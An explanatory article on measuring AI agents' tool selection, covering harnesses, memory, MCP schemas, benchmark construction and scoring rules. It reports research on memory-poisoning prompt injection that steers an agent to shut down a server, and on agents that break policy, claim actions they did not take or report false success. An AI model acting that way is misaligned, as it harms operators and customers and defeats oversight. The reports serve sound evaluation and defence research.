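# Measuring how accurately and how safely AI agents select tools, across benchmarks, backbone models and memory systems

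## What does it mean for an agent to select a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools, receive the results and act again. A tool is ordinary software that the model can request by name, such as a function that sends an email, searches a database, issues a refund or restarts a server. Tool selection is the agent's choice of one of these tools, or of none. When an agent calls the wrong tool to fix a crashed server, the mistake affects the server directly, whereas a person can still ignore a chatbot's bad advice.

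Researchers test tool selection with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring what the agent does. Some measure how often the agent picks a correct tool, and others measure how often an attacker can make it pick a wrong one. Both results can depend on the language model, the software around it and the way the agent stores and recalls earlier work.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) uses *backbone model* for the language model itself, which keeps no memory between calls and cannot act on its own. The *harness* is the software that runs the loop. It supplies the prompts, presents the tools, reads the model's output, executes the tool calls and manages the model's context at each step.

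### One turn of the loop

An agent that looks after a company's servers might receive an alert that one of them, web-07, has stopped answering requests. Because the backbone model has no memory, the harness has to gather the information the model needs about the fault and send it as text.

Part of that text may come from a *memory system*, the component that stores records across sessions and returns some of them later. Memory systems often rewrite what they store. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a separate language-model call processes each raw record, and only the processed version is stored. The call may summarise the record, extract facts from it or reword it. When a new task comes in, the system turns the situation into a search query and fetches a small set of matching records. For web-07, it might return a note that the same machine ran out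 of disk space in March. The model reads the note alongside the alert, and the note can influence which tool it chooses even if the note is inaccurate.

The harness also has to show the model its tools. It can list a dozen tools in full, but a large library takes up a lot of text. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a documentation page from the company that makes the Claude models, puts the tool definitions of a typical setup with five connected services at about 55,000 tokens (the fragments of words in which a model reads text), all loaded before the agent does any work. *Tool retrieval* is a search step that narrows a large library to a short list before the model chooses. In Anthropic's version, the model writes a search query, and the service matches it against the tools' names, descriptions and arguments and returns up to five definitions by default. Retrieval is already a kind of selection,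 because if the search misses the right tool, the model cannot pick it without searching again.

What the model reads about each tool is a *tool schema*: a name, a description and a list of parameters. A schema for a diagnostic tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "diagnose_process",
  "description": "Inspect the logs of one server to find the cause of a fault. Changes nothing.",
  "inputSchema": {
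    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "server_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["server_id"]
  }
}
```

The layout follows the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems. The model receives the schema but not the program behind it, so it cannot detect when a tool described as changing nothing actually deletes a file.

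Having read the alert, the memory records and the schemas, the model emits a call:

```json
{
  "name": "diagnose_process",
  "arguments": { "server_id": "web-07" }
}
```

The call is still only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract in which the model produces a structured request and other software carries it out. The harness parses the call from the model's output, runs the function, and adds the result (such as a log with a "disk full" message) to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which emits another call or a final answer. An early mistake therefore stays in the conversation and can affect what the agent does next.

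Calls can also fail. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current version of that part of the standard, separates errors in the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from errors that arise when a tool runs, such as a date in the wrong format. It recommends that the harness pass the second kind to the model, which can often correct the call and retry. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but there may be nobody available to do so when an agent handles alerts overnight.

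### Four decisions in one call

A tool call involves four decisions: whether to use a tool at all, which tool to use, what arguments to pass, and how to order the call relative to others. *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tests the first two because earlier benchmarks had mostly examined how models fill in parameters and handle results. *Agent Seer* (2026) scores all four separately.

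Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, isolate the decision whether to use a tool by running every question under three conditions. In one the model has no tool, in another it must use the tool, and in the last it decides for itself. For a question *x*, the utility of the tool is the difference between the forced and the tool-free score:

Δ(x) = s_always(x) − s_none(x)

The utility can be negative, since a web search may bring in misleading material about something the model already knew. On 500 requests to describe people, places and other entities, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose whether to search, it did so for 32% of requests and scored 0.85. A policy that chose the better option for each request with hindsight would have searched for 39% of them and scored 0.94. The model searched nearly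 as often as that policy but scored no higher than it did without search, so it must often have searched on the wrong requests. However, no agent could reach 0.94 by judgement alone, because the policy takes the better of two outcomes that each contain some luck.

An agent may have different reasons for not calling a tool. If the operator writes "the server is down" and the agent looks after forty servers, it should ask which one. If no available tool can help, it should call none. *RealControlBench* (2026) tests these choices with 3,109 cases, of which 1,226 require a call, 873 a question to the user and 1,010 no call. An agent that always calls a tool would fail about three in five. Some models behave roughly like this. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) attached tools to questions that needed none and found a gap of 89 percentage points in accuracy between Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two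 open models of almost the same size.

The harness can take this decision away from the model. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists a setting that lets the model call zero, one or several tools, and others that require at least one call, force a particular tool or forbid calls. A benchmark that requires calls cannot test whether the agent refrains from calling tools when it should.

*Tool-selection accuracy* is the share of test cases in which the agent picks a tool that the benchmark counts as correct. Scoring rules differ considerably between benchmarks. An agent can score high and still make serious mistakes in the arguments it passes to the tool. If web-07 has failed and the agent enters web-08 instead, running a diagnostic tool wastes a minute, but running a shutdown tool takes down a healthy machine.

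A single failed run can also contain more than one of the four kinds of error. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) classifies each failure by the first condition it meets in an ordered list. The list starts with forbidden tools, followed by runs that ended before making any change, calls in the wrong order, and finally wrong parameter values. A run in which the agent used a forbidden tool and also entered a wrong date counts only as a forbidden-tool failure, so the reported number of argument errors is a minimum.

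### A server fault, read three ways

The fault on web-07 follows an example from Zhang and colleagues. The agent has two relevant tools: `diagnose_process()`, which inspects the logs to find the cause, and `terminate_instance()`, which shuts the server down at once. Both are legitimate tools that an operations team needs. Terminating the server may be right once a diagnosis has shown that it is beyond repair, but it is unsafe as a first step because it cuts off whatever the server was still doing and may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

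Suppose the agent calls `terminate_instance()` first. If web-07 is an unused test machine, this is an ordinary error. The agent has failed the task, and someone loses a few minutes rebuilding the machine.

If web-07 is processing customers' orders, the same call is a safety failure even without an attacker, because the agent acted before it knew enough. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests for this by checking whether the agent had established the required facts before each action with outside effects. Across ten combinations of model and harness, agents could be good at judging a proposed action on paper but much worse at working through a live case, where they often investigated too little or acted too soon. By this standard, even a termination that turns out well can be a fault if the agent had no grounds for it at the time.

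Benchmarks for operations work have begun to score the effects of an agent's actions. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), the agent repairs faults in running services, and a program checks the repair under continuing traffic or after a restart. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) scores repairs and separately reports the share of an agent's actions that reach beyond the affected part of the system or break an explicit safety rule. An agent that fixed every fault by restarting the entire site would do well on the repair score and badly on the separate measure.

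The call may also result from an attack. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in data the agent reads, such as a log file, a web page or a tool description, to change what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues study records planted in long-term memory, which the agent retrieves when it searches its memory during a fault and which make it more likely to choose the hazardous tool. An operator reviewing the incident finds a legitimate tool, a valid argument and a call the agent had permission to make.

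The harness logs the same line in all three situations, so counting terminations cannot distinguish carelessness from sabotage. An attack success rate (the share of attacked cases that end as the attacker wanted) also includes the servers that the agent would have shut down anyway, so an experimenter has to run the same faults with and without the planted text.

### Whose score is it?

A benchmark score measures the model, harness, memory and tools together, but readers usually credit it to the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call this an identification problem. A gap between two models' scores may come from the models, but it may also come from how well each fits the harness, changes in the test environment or how the scorer grades.

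Measured accuracy depends on tool retrieval and parsing as well as on the model. Suppose retrieval puts the right tool on the short list in 90% of cases, the model picks it from the list in 95% of those, and the parser accepts 98% of the resulting calls. Without retries, the measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%. A flawless model would raise this to about 88%, while flawless retrieval and parsing with the original model would raise it to 95%.

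The parser's effect on the recorded result is easy to overlook. Zhu and colleagues note that some models write their calls as plain text, sometimes with a small error such as a stray comma. A strict parser records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the text and continues. With a strict parser, the agent on web-07 could choose `diagnose_process()` correctly and still be recorded as having failed.

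Memory also affects which tool an agent selects. Zhang and colleagues write the agent's choice as a probability, π(t | s, M), the chance that it picks tool *t* given the state *s* of the task and the set *M* of memory records it has retrieved. A different memory system supplies a different *M*, so the choice can change even if the model stays the same. The wording of the prompt can change the choice too. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, the information in the agent's instructions mattered more than the size of the backbone model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model working together.

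Zhu and colleagues want researchers to compare models in the same harness and environment, much as hardware testers run every graphics card on the same platform with the same driver. Such a test can show which model contributes more under that harness. Customers need a different test to find out which finished product works best, because each product's makers have fitted the harness to the model.

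A fixed harness can also favor some models. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact schemas of certain tools, including one for shell commands and one for editing files, and reports that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. A benchmark that uses those schemas therefore gives Claude an advantage it would lose if the same tools were worded differently.

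## How is a tool-use benchmark built?

To build a tool-use benchmark, researchers collect tools, write requests that require them, choose which other tools the model sees alongside the correct one, and specify the expected answer. If the agent has to react to the results of its calls, they also need an environment that responds. Then they check the test items for mistakes. A choice at any of these steps can change what the score measures.

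Four well-known benchmarks differ at almost every step of their construction. MetaTool tests a single choice from a short list of tools. ToolBench connects an agent to a library of thousands of web services. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began with single calls and now includes longer tasks such as web research. τ²-bench puts the agent in a customer-service job, with a simulated customer, a written policy and a database.

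### Collecting tools and writing requests

Huang and colleagues built MetaTool from the names and descriptions of 390 ChatGPT plugins. Many plugins did the same job, so a request for tomorrow's weather had several right answers, and scoring against only one would have marked the others wrong. The team therefore clustered the tools by the similarity of their descriptions, merged near-duplicates by hand and split up tools that did several jobs. One merged tool, `FinanceTool`, replaces 22 plugins. Each single-tool request now has one correct answer, but the benchmark no longer tests how agents choose between services that do nearly the same thing at different prices or with different coverage, a choice they can face in practice.

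ToolBench is much larger. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,853 tools for it from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services. Each tool offers one or more APIs, functions that a program can call over the internet. After filtering out broken and unreliable services, the team kept 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs, many of which overlap.

Language models wrote the requests for both MetaTool and ToolBench, starting from the tools. For MetaTool, ChatGPT and GPT-4 used a tool's description to write what a user might say. The prompts varied the tone, the amount of detail and the user's mood, so one request for a video summary comes from somebody who is feeling down. For ToolBench, ChatGPT was given a few APIs and wrote requests that involved them. Tools drawn at random from the whole library rarely fit into one sensible request, so for multi-tool requests ToolBench drew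 two to five tools from the same category or collection on the marketplace.

Working backwards from tool to request ensures that a plausible tool exists for nearly every request. It also tends to carry the wording of the tool's description into the request, which probably makes the match easier than it would be for a real operator who writes "the site is acting up" without having read the schema of `diagnose_process`. Huang and colleagues removed requests that contained the tool's name, but a close paraphrase can still reveal the correct tool. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, relied less on generated text by combining functions and prompts from experts with others that users had contributed.

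### Choosing the competing tools

Choosing a weather tool from a list that otherwise contains only tax calculators is easy, so it is weak evidence that a model can select tools well. MetaTool therefore uses different tool lists in its four subtasks.

For the *similar tools* subtask, Huang and colleagues listed the right tool with the tools whose descriptions were closest to its own. They measured closeness with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts. The *user scenarios* subtask uses lists that a particular product might offer, such as ten tools for students or for finance staff, or the 5, 10 or 15 most popular tools. In the *no suitable tool* subtask, the right tool is missing and the correct answer is "none". In the *several tools* subtask, the model must find two right tools among unrelated ones.

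The way the "none" cases were built limits what they can test. Huang and colleagues removed the right tool and the tools most similar to it, because a similar tool might also have done the job, making "none" the wrong answer. The remaining tools are plainly irrelevant, so a model can do well on these cases and still choose a nearly right tool when one is available, such as one that restarts the database when the fault is in the web server.

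*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives MetaTool's size as 199 tools and 4,287 cases, whereas the original paper counts 195 tools after merging. The figure of 199 fits the sampling rule of five requests per tool, which gives 995 cases for similar tools and another 995 for no suitable tool. User scenarios add 1,800 cases and the several-tools subtask adds 497, for a total of 4,287. User scenarios make up 42% of the cases and several tools only 12%, so a model that is poor at combining tools can still have a high average over all cases.

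ToolBench has two settings. In one, the model receives the small set of APIs that ChatGPT used to write the request, so most of the search is already done. In the other, a retriever picks five APIs from the whole library. A model that Qin and colleagues trained on ToolBench completed 66.7% of tasks with the supplied APIs and 67.3% with the retrieved ones. The lack of a clear drop suggests that other APIs could also complete the tasks, and Qin and colleagues explain that the retriever often found similar ones that worked better.

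### Fixing the expected answer

MetaTool stores the answer to each request as one tool name, two tool names or "none". Fixed answers are harder to write for ToolBench, because its services overlap and change over time, and many sequences of calls can satisfy the same request. Qin and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT judge whether the agent had completed the task, instead of fixing a correct sequence.

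Each ToolBench task comes with a reference solution by GPT-3.5 that includes irrelevant tools, so researchers who want to measure tool selection have to add the correct answers themselves. For *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024), three experts selected the correct tools by hand for two sets of 200 tasks. If scored against GPT-3.5's solutions, an agent that skipped the unnecessary calls would have lost points.

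A third option is to specify the correct result and let the agent choose how to reach it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, stores the changes that a correct agent should make to a database. The agent can look up orders and customers in any sequence, as long as it ends with the right changes and gives the customer the required information. This measures the combined outcome of many tool choices, so an agent that opens the wrong order and then corrects itself can still pass.

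The method only works if each task has a single correct outcome, which takes careful writing. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions, but the shop's policy does not allow both a return and an exchange. The task's author had to add that the customer would prefer whichever option saves more money. Otherwise, the simulated customer might choose a return in one run and an exchange in the next.

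### Building an environment that responds

A benchmark of single calls doesn't need an environment. Patil and colleagues check the structure of each call instead of running the tool, which let them cover thousands of functions. But because the agent never sees a result, the test cannot show whether the agent would recover from an error message.

ToolBench used real services, some of which soon became unavailable. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, tried the APIs within about a year of the original paper and found that only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Some services had gone offline and others denied access. They reran four of the original methods, and all scored lower than in the published results. To check whether failing services could cause such a drop, they switched off some working tools, and scores fell. A model tested in 2024 would therefore have scored lower than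 an equally good model tested in 2023.

StableToolBench replaces the services with a virtual server. When the agent makes a call, the server first looks for a stored response to the same call. If there is none, it tries the real API. If that also fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible response based on the API's documentation and up to five real responses, where they exist. The server stores each new response for reuse. Other researchers have adopted StableToolBench, and *CodeTool* (2025) gives the inaccessible APIs as the reason.

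After the repair, an agent may receive a sensible answer from a service that no longer exists, and the answer may contain invented facts. This matters less for comparing how models choose and combine tools than for finding out whether they can finish real work.

Yao and colleagues built their tools as short Python functions that read or change a database without using outside services, so the same call on the same data always has the same result. The retail version has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline version has 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. The agent has to get the details through conversation, which differs from run to run.

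The agent also receives a written policy. The tools enforce some of its rules, for example by returning an error if the agent enters a payment method the customer does not have. These rules test whether the agent can recover from an error. Other rules appear only in the text, so the benchmark can test whether the agent follows instructions that no tool enforces. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. *T1-Bench* (2026) has a similar setup, with a simulated customer, fixed data and working tools across several service domains.

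In these retail and airline tasks, only the agent can act. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the simulated customer has 30 for a simulated phone. If the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to talk the customer through turning that mode off. Success was around 20 percentage points higher in a version without a customer, where the agent controlled every tool. A low score in the normal version can therefore come from poor instructions to the customer as well as from choosing the wrong fix.

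### Checking the items

Huang and colleagues reviewed MetaTool's roughly 29,000 requests by hand and kept about 21,000, from which they drew the test cases. They removed repetitive requests, tools with unclear descriptions, and sums that a model could do without a tool. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous tasks by giving each retail task to an agent more than 40 times. They inspected every task that the agent rarely or never solved, since the cause could be a vague instruction rather than a weak agent.

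Guo and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,100 ToolBench tasks as solvable or unsolvable, and kept 765. This filter removes impossible tasks, but it can also remove hard ones that these early-2024 models misclassified.

If a program builds the tasks, software can also do some of the checking. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, each fault comes with code that creates it (turning on airplane mode), code that fixes it (turning it off) and code that tests the result (whether the phone has service). Barres and colleagues combined faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks. Software confirmed for each task that the full set of fixes solves the problem and that no partial set does. They then selected 114 tasks with a balanced mix of problem types and lengths.

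The simulated customer can still make a well-designed task unreliable, for instance by giving the agent wrong information. Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 40% of the retail conversations they checked and critical errors in 12%. In telecom, the figures were 16% and 6%. They attribute the lower telecom rates to the simulated phone, because the customer reads the phone's status directly and has fewer chances to make things up.

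### From single calls to long tasks

BFCL's first version tested single turns, in which the model answers one request with one or more function calls. Its "simple" categories involve almost no selection, and *ParaTool* (2026) left out two of them because the request already specifies the tool. Other categories offer several functions or need several calls at once, and some offer no relevant function, so the model should decline to call one.

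The second version added the user-contributed functions. BFCL labels them "live" because users contributed them, not because the services are running. Version 3 added multi-turn conversations, in which earlier calls change the state of a simulated system. Some of these conversations lack a necessary function or piece of information, and the agent should notice. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, version 4 added tests of web search and memory, for a total of 22 task sets. The search tasks use a real search service, so what the agent finds can change from month to month.

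The overall score has changed along with the tasks. In version 4, agentic tasks (web search and memory) count for 40% and multi-turn tasks for 30%. User-contributed single-turn calls, the original single-turn calls and cases with nothing relevant to call count for 10% each. EvalScope gives a sample run with ten cases per task set, in which Alibaba's model Qwen-Plus scored 85% on both kinds of single-turn call, 95% on declining to call an irrelevant tool, 38% on multi-turn tasks and 36% on agentic ones. Its overall score is 52% with the official weights but would be 68% with equal weights. Ten cases per set are too few to judge the model, but the difference shows why a BFCL score from an early version cannot be compared with one from version 4.

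### Benchmarks on MCP servers

More recent benchmarks connect agents to working MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks and 70 servers with 527 tools. MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks on 36 servers with 220 tools. Human annotators wrote the tasks for both. They avoided naming tools or servers in the MCP-Atlas requests, which typically need three to six tool calls each.

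In LiveMCPBench the agent has to search the whole collection, so the benchmark also tests retrieval. MCP-Atlas gives the agent a smaller selection for each task, containing the necessary tools and plausible distractors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) classifies the server collections as fixed, but the data behind a server can change. If a task depends on today's news or prices, its correct answer changes even though the tool list stays the same. Both benchmarks use LLM judges, which can accept answers that differ in wording. Both also depend on outside services that can change or close, as happened with ToolBench.

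| Benchmark | Source of tools | Author of requests | Tools the model can choose from | Steps | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool | ChatGPT plugins, merged | Language models, with human checks | A short list | Single | None |
| ToolBench | 16,464 APIs on RapidAPI | ChatGPT | A few supplied APIs, or 5 retrieved | Multiple | Live |
| StableToolBench | Same as ToolBench | Same as ToolBench | Same as ToolBench | Multiple | Stored and simulated responses, some live |
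| BFCL V4 | Experts and users | Experts and users | One or several functions | Both | None for most single-turn calls; simulated systems; live web search |
| τ²-bench | Written for the benchmark | Researchers; a program combines telecom faults | 12 or 13, depending on the domain | Multiple | Fixed database and simulated customer |
| LiveMCPBench | 70 MCP servers | Human annotators | 527, through search | Multiple | Working servers, some live data |
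| MCP-Atlas | 36 MCP servers | Human annotators | A selection with distractors | Multiple | Working servers, some live data |

### What happens as a benchmark ages

Most of these benchmarks are public, so their tasks can end up in the training data of later models. A model may then remember an answer that it could not have worked out. To detect this, Lee and colleagues describe sampling a model's output many times and checking whether the versions are nearly identical, since memorised text varies less. Developers can also train for a benchmark without copying its test items. Qin and colleagues published 126,486 solved requests as training data, and Barres and colleagues mention a project that generates conversations to train agents for τ-bench. An agent trained this way may score well on the benchmark but do worse with unfamiliar tools.

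A program that generates tasks offers some protection against leaks, because it can replace leaked combinations with new ones. In τ²-bench, however, the new ones would still come from the same 15 groups of faults.

Expected answers can also go out of date. MetaTool's separate test of whether to use a tool includes 515 requests, some of them complex calculations, that the models of 2023 could not answer well alone. A newer model that does such a calculation correctly without a tool would be marked wrong. Huang and colleagues expected this and recorded why each tool was necessary, so that later users could drop the cases that no longer apply.

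Saturation occurs when most models score so high that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and it can happen quickly. When Barres and colleagues published τ²-bench in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the telecom tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 34%. Two months later, OpenAI reported 97% for GPT-5. However, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded only 30% for GPT-5 on τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, using a different harness. A "τ-bench score" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the domain, the release and the harness.

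Scores may also stop rising because some of the remaining cases have more than one defensible answer, despite the merging. On MetaTool's similar-tools task, Lee and colleagues measured 80% for GPT-4.1 mini and 76% for the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the people Huang and colleagues tested reached 86%.

Maintainers release corrected versions of benchmarks. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has repaired tasks and code in later releases, and Vaghasiya and colleagues have published corrected answers and scoring code after auditing BFCL, τ²-bench, LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas. A correction makes new scores more accurate, but they can't be compared with old ones unless somebody reruns the old models. That is possible only while those models remain available, and companies regularly withdraw them.

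## When does a tool choice count as correct?

Benchmarks use five main kinds of scoring rule. Four check the run against a stored answer, comparing either the tool names, the complete calls, the sequence of calls or the final state of the system. In the fifth, a language model grades the run. These rules can score the same run differently, especially if the agent reaches the goal by a route the benchmark's designers did not expect.

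Suppose an operator writes, "Archive the error log on web-07 and restart the web server." The benchmark stores two reference calls:

```
move_file(server="web-07", source="/logs/error.log", target="/archive/error.log")
restart_service(server="web-07", service="web")
```

One agent copies the log, deletes the original and then restarts the service:

```
copy_file(server="web-07", source="/logs/error.log", target="/archive/error.log")
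delete_file(server="web-07", path="/logs/error.log")
restart_service(server="web-07", service="web")
```

This copy-and-delete run leaves web-07 exactly as the operator wanted. Another agent makes the two reference calls but enters the wrong server, web-08, in `move_file`. It therefore moves a log the operator didn't ask about and leaves the requested one in place.

### Matching names and whole calls

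A name match checks only which tools the agent called. It accepts the wrong-server run and rejects the copy-and-delete run, but the operator would do the reverse. MetaTool scores answers by name, which is reasonable because it merges tools that do the same job and tests only the choice of tool.

A structural match also checks the arguments. BFCL turns each call into an *abstract syntax tree*, a representation of code that separates the function name, parameters and values, and ignores spacing and punctuation. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), the check is strict about the function's name and parameters and has rules for each data type, such as requiring list items to be in the expected order. If a request needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole answer. *UniACE* (2026), which rewrites BFCL's rules as instructions for an LLM judge, also requires the exact number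 of calls.

The wrong-server run fails this check because "web-08" is not an accepted value. The copy-and-delete run fails too, since it has three calls instead of two.

For text arguments, whether an answer counts as correct depends on the scorer's list of accepted values. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, reworded a BFCL request about the humidity in Miami. The models entered "Miami, FL", but the list contained only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", so the scorer marked a correct answer wrong. *CONFETTI* (2025) avoids such failures by giving partial credit for text that is close in meaning. This works better for city names than for server names, because "web-07" and "web-08" are nearly identical as text but refer to different servers.

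### Comparing the final state

A final-state check, such as τ-bench's, ignores the agent's route and looks only at the outcome. The reward for a τ-bench task is a product:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the agent's final database is identical to the correct one, and 0 otherwise. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the amount of a refund, and 0 otherwise. An agent that issues the correct refund but tells the user the wrong amount therefore scores 0 for the task.

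The copy-and-delete run passes a final-state check if the comparison ignores details such as the archived file's creation time. The wrong-server run fails. State checks can also find errors that don't appear in the conversation. In a case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a user wanted an automatic email reply turned off. The call returned no error and the agent reported success, but it had stored text in a true-or-false field. The system treats any text there as true, so the reply stayed on.

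However, an agent can reach the correct final state through a bad procedure. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can earn the full τ-bench reward even if it issues a return without the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined the successful τ-bench runs of three models and found violations in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model and domain. The violations included breaking a policy, misstating it to the customer and claiming actions that the agent had not taken. GPT-5 graded the runs and was also one of the three models, so the exact shares are uncertain.

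Some rule violations don't matter to the customer. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of its 58 perfect-reward runs. But its most common violation across all runs, sending a message and a tool call at the same time, often has no effect on the outcome.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the checker's code for BFCL's multi-turn tests and found two conditions for passing a turn. The publicly visible state must match the reference, and the agent's calls must return every result that the reference calls returned. The copy-and-delete run could still fail if `move_file` returns a confirmation that the other tools do not. The checker does not penalize extra calls as long as both conditions hold, so an agent could delete a file, recreate it and still pass.

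To count such calls, Kovalenko and Redchych classified 24 of BFCL's 128 multi-turn functions as destructive because they delete data, move money, reach other people or act on the physical world. They then rescored saved runs and failed any conversation with a destructive call missing from the reference, or with a repeated write such as posting the same message twice. On the basic multi-turn tasks, the open model Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell from 77.0% to 62.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and took the lead. The stricter rule would also fail the copy-and-delete run for its extra `delete_file`, even though the log is safe in the archive.

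### Comparing sequences and using a judge

Comparing the run with a reference sequence can show whether the agent ran `diagnose_process` before `terminate_instance`, which the final state of web-07 cannot show because a diagnosis changes nothing. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) uses three versions of this comparison. Exact match requires the agent to call all the reference tools in the same order. The *longest common subsequence* measures how much of the reference order the agent kept, even if it made other calls in between. *F1* ignores order and combines the share of the agent's calls that are in the reference with the share of the reference calls that the agent made.

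In the copy-and-delete run, one of the three calls is in the reference (precision 1/3), and the run includes one of the two reference tools (recall 1/2). Its F1 on tool names is 2 × (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. The wrong-server run scores 1.0 because this F1 compares only tool names. A sequence check detects this mistake only if it also compares arguments.

An LLM judge can accept routes that nobody wrote down, but its verdict depends on what it is asked to check. A judge asked whether the agent fulfilled the request would probably accept the copy-and-delete run. It should reject the wrong-server run, but could overlook a single digit in a long log. *PluginEval* (2026) gives its judge a human-verified list of reference calls and tells it to accept only arguments that mean the same. That judge can accept "Miami, FL" without a list of every spelling, but it would probably reject the copy-and-delete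 run, because being a plausible alternative is not enough to pass.

| Scoring rule | Copy-and-delete run | Wrong-server run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | Fail | Pass |
| Structure of the whole calls | Fail | Fail |
| Final state | Pass | Fail |
| Sequence of tool names | Fail, or 0.4 with partial credit | Pass |
| LLM judge, request only | Probably pass | Fail, if the judge notices the server |
| LLM judge, tied to reference calls | Probably fail | Fail |

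Some benchmarks use several rules. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares databases and, in 30 cases where that comparison alone cannot determine whether the agent succeeded, adds a yes-or-no question about the agent's final message. τ-bench can check individual actions as well as the outcome. However, *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that most tasks leave the action checks out of the main reward.

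### From one call to a whole task

Tool-selection accuracy counts only the choice of tool. Two other measures cover the rest of the call and the whole task:

- **Argument accuracy given the right tool** is the number of cases with a correct tool and correct arguments, divided by the cases with a correct tool.
- **Task success** is the share of whole tasks that pass the benchmark's rule, whether that rule concerns the final state, the sequence or a judge's verdict.

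Multiplying tool-selection accuracy by argument accuracy gives the share of cases where the whole call is correct. An agent that picks the right tool in 90% of cases and fills in the arguments correctly in 80% of those gets 72% of calls right.

Models can rank differently on choosing the right tool and on identifying its parameters. Lee and colleagues tested models on RoTBench, which scores the two separately across 105 cases. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool in 58.1% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 49.5%, but Qwen got the parameters right more often, in 20.0% of cases against 17.1%. Dividing each model's parameter score by its tool score gives its parameter accuracy when it chose the right tool, about 40% for Qwen and 29% for Llama.

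Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent chooses the right tool 97% of the time and then gets the arguments right 98% of the time, about 95% of its calls are correct. If a task takes *n* calls and all must be correct, the chance of success is

P(success) = pⁿ

where *p* is the chance that a single call is correct. With *p* = 0.95 and ten calls, the result is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 90% per call it is 35%, and for a 90% chance of finishing the task the agent needs about 99% per call.

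This formula assumes that steps are independent, so a mistake in one call doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next, and that any mistake makes the whole task fail. An agent that reads an error message and retries will do better than the formula predicts, while one misled by its own earlier mistake may do worse. Mistakes can also be concentrated in a few difficult tasks, which leaves more of the others free of errors.

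### When no tool fits

Models often call a tool even when none fits the request. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for the area of a triangle when the only available tool calculated body-mass index. Gemma-3-4B called the tool anyway and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. The call was well formed, so a parser would have accepted it.

In an irrelevance test, none of the tools offered can serve the request, and the model passes if it makes no call. BFCL has two sets of these cases. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) ran BFCL's irrelevance test in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* and found that leading models passed 80.2% of cases on average and open models 62.5%. Those results are from April 2026, so the strongest current models may do better.

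If a benchmark omits requests that need no tool, a model that always calls a tool can score higher than one that usually abstains when it should. Suppose 80 of 100 requests need a tool and 20 do not. The first model always makes a call and gets 75 of the 80 right. The second gets only 70 right but correctly abstains on 18 of the other 20. The first model scores higher on the requests that need a tool (94% to 88%) but lower on all 100 (75% to 88%).

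Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal on MetaTool. Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen2.5-3B by 61.5% to 48.7% when the models had to choose between similar tools, but when no suitable tool was available, Qwen answered correctly in 83.6% of cases and Llama in 53.5%.

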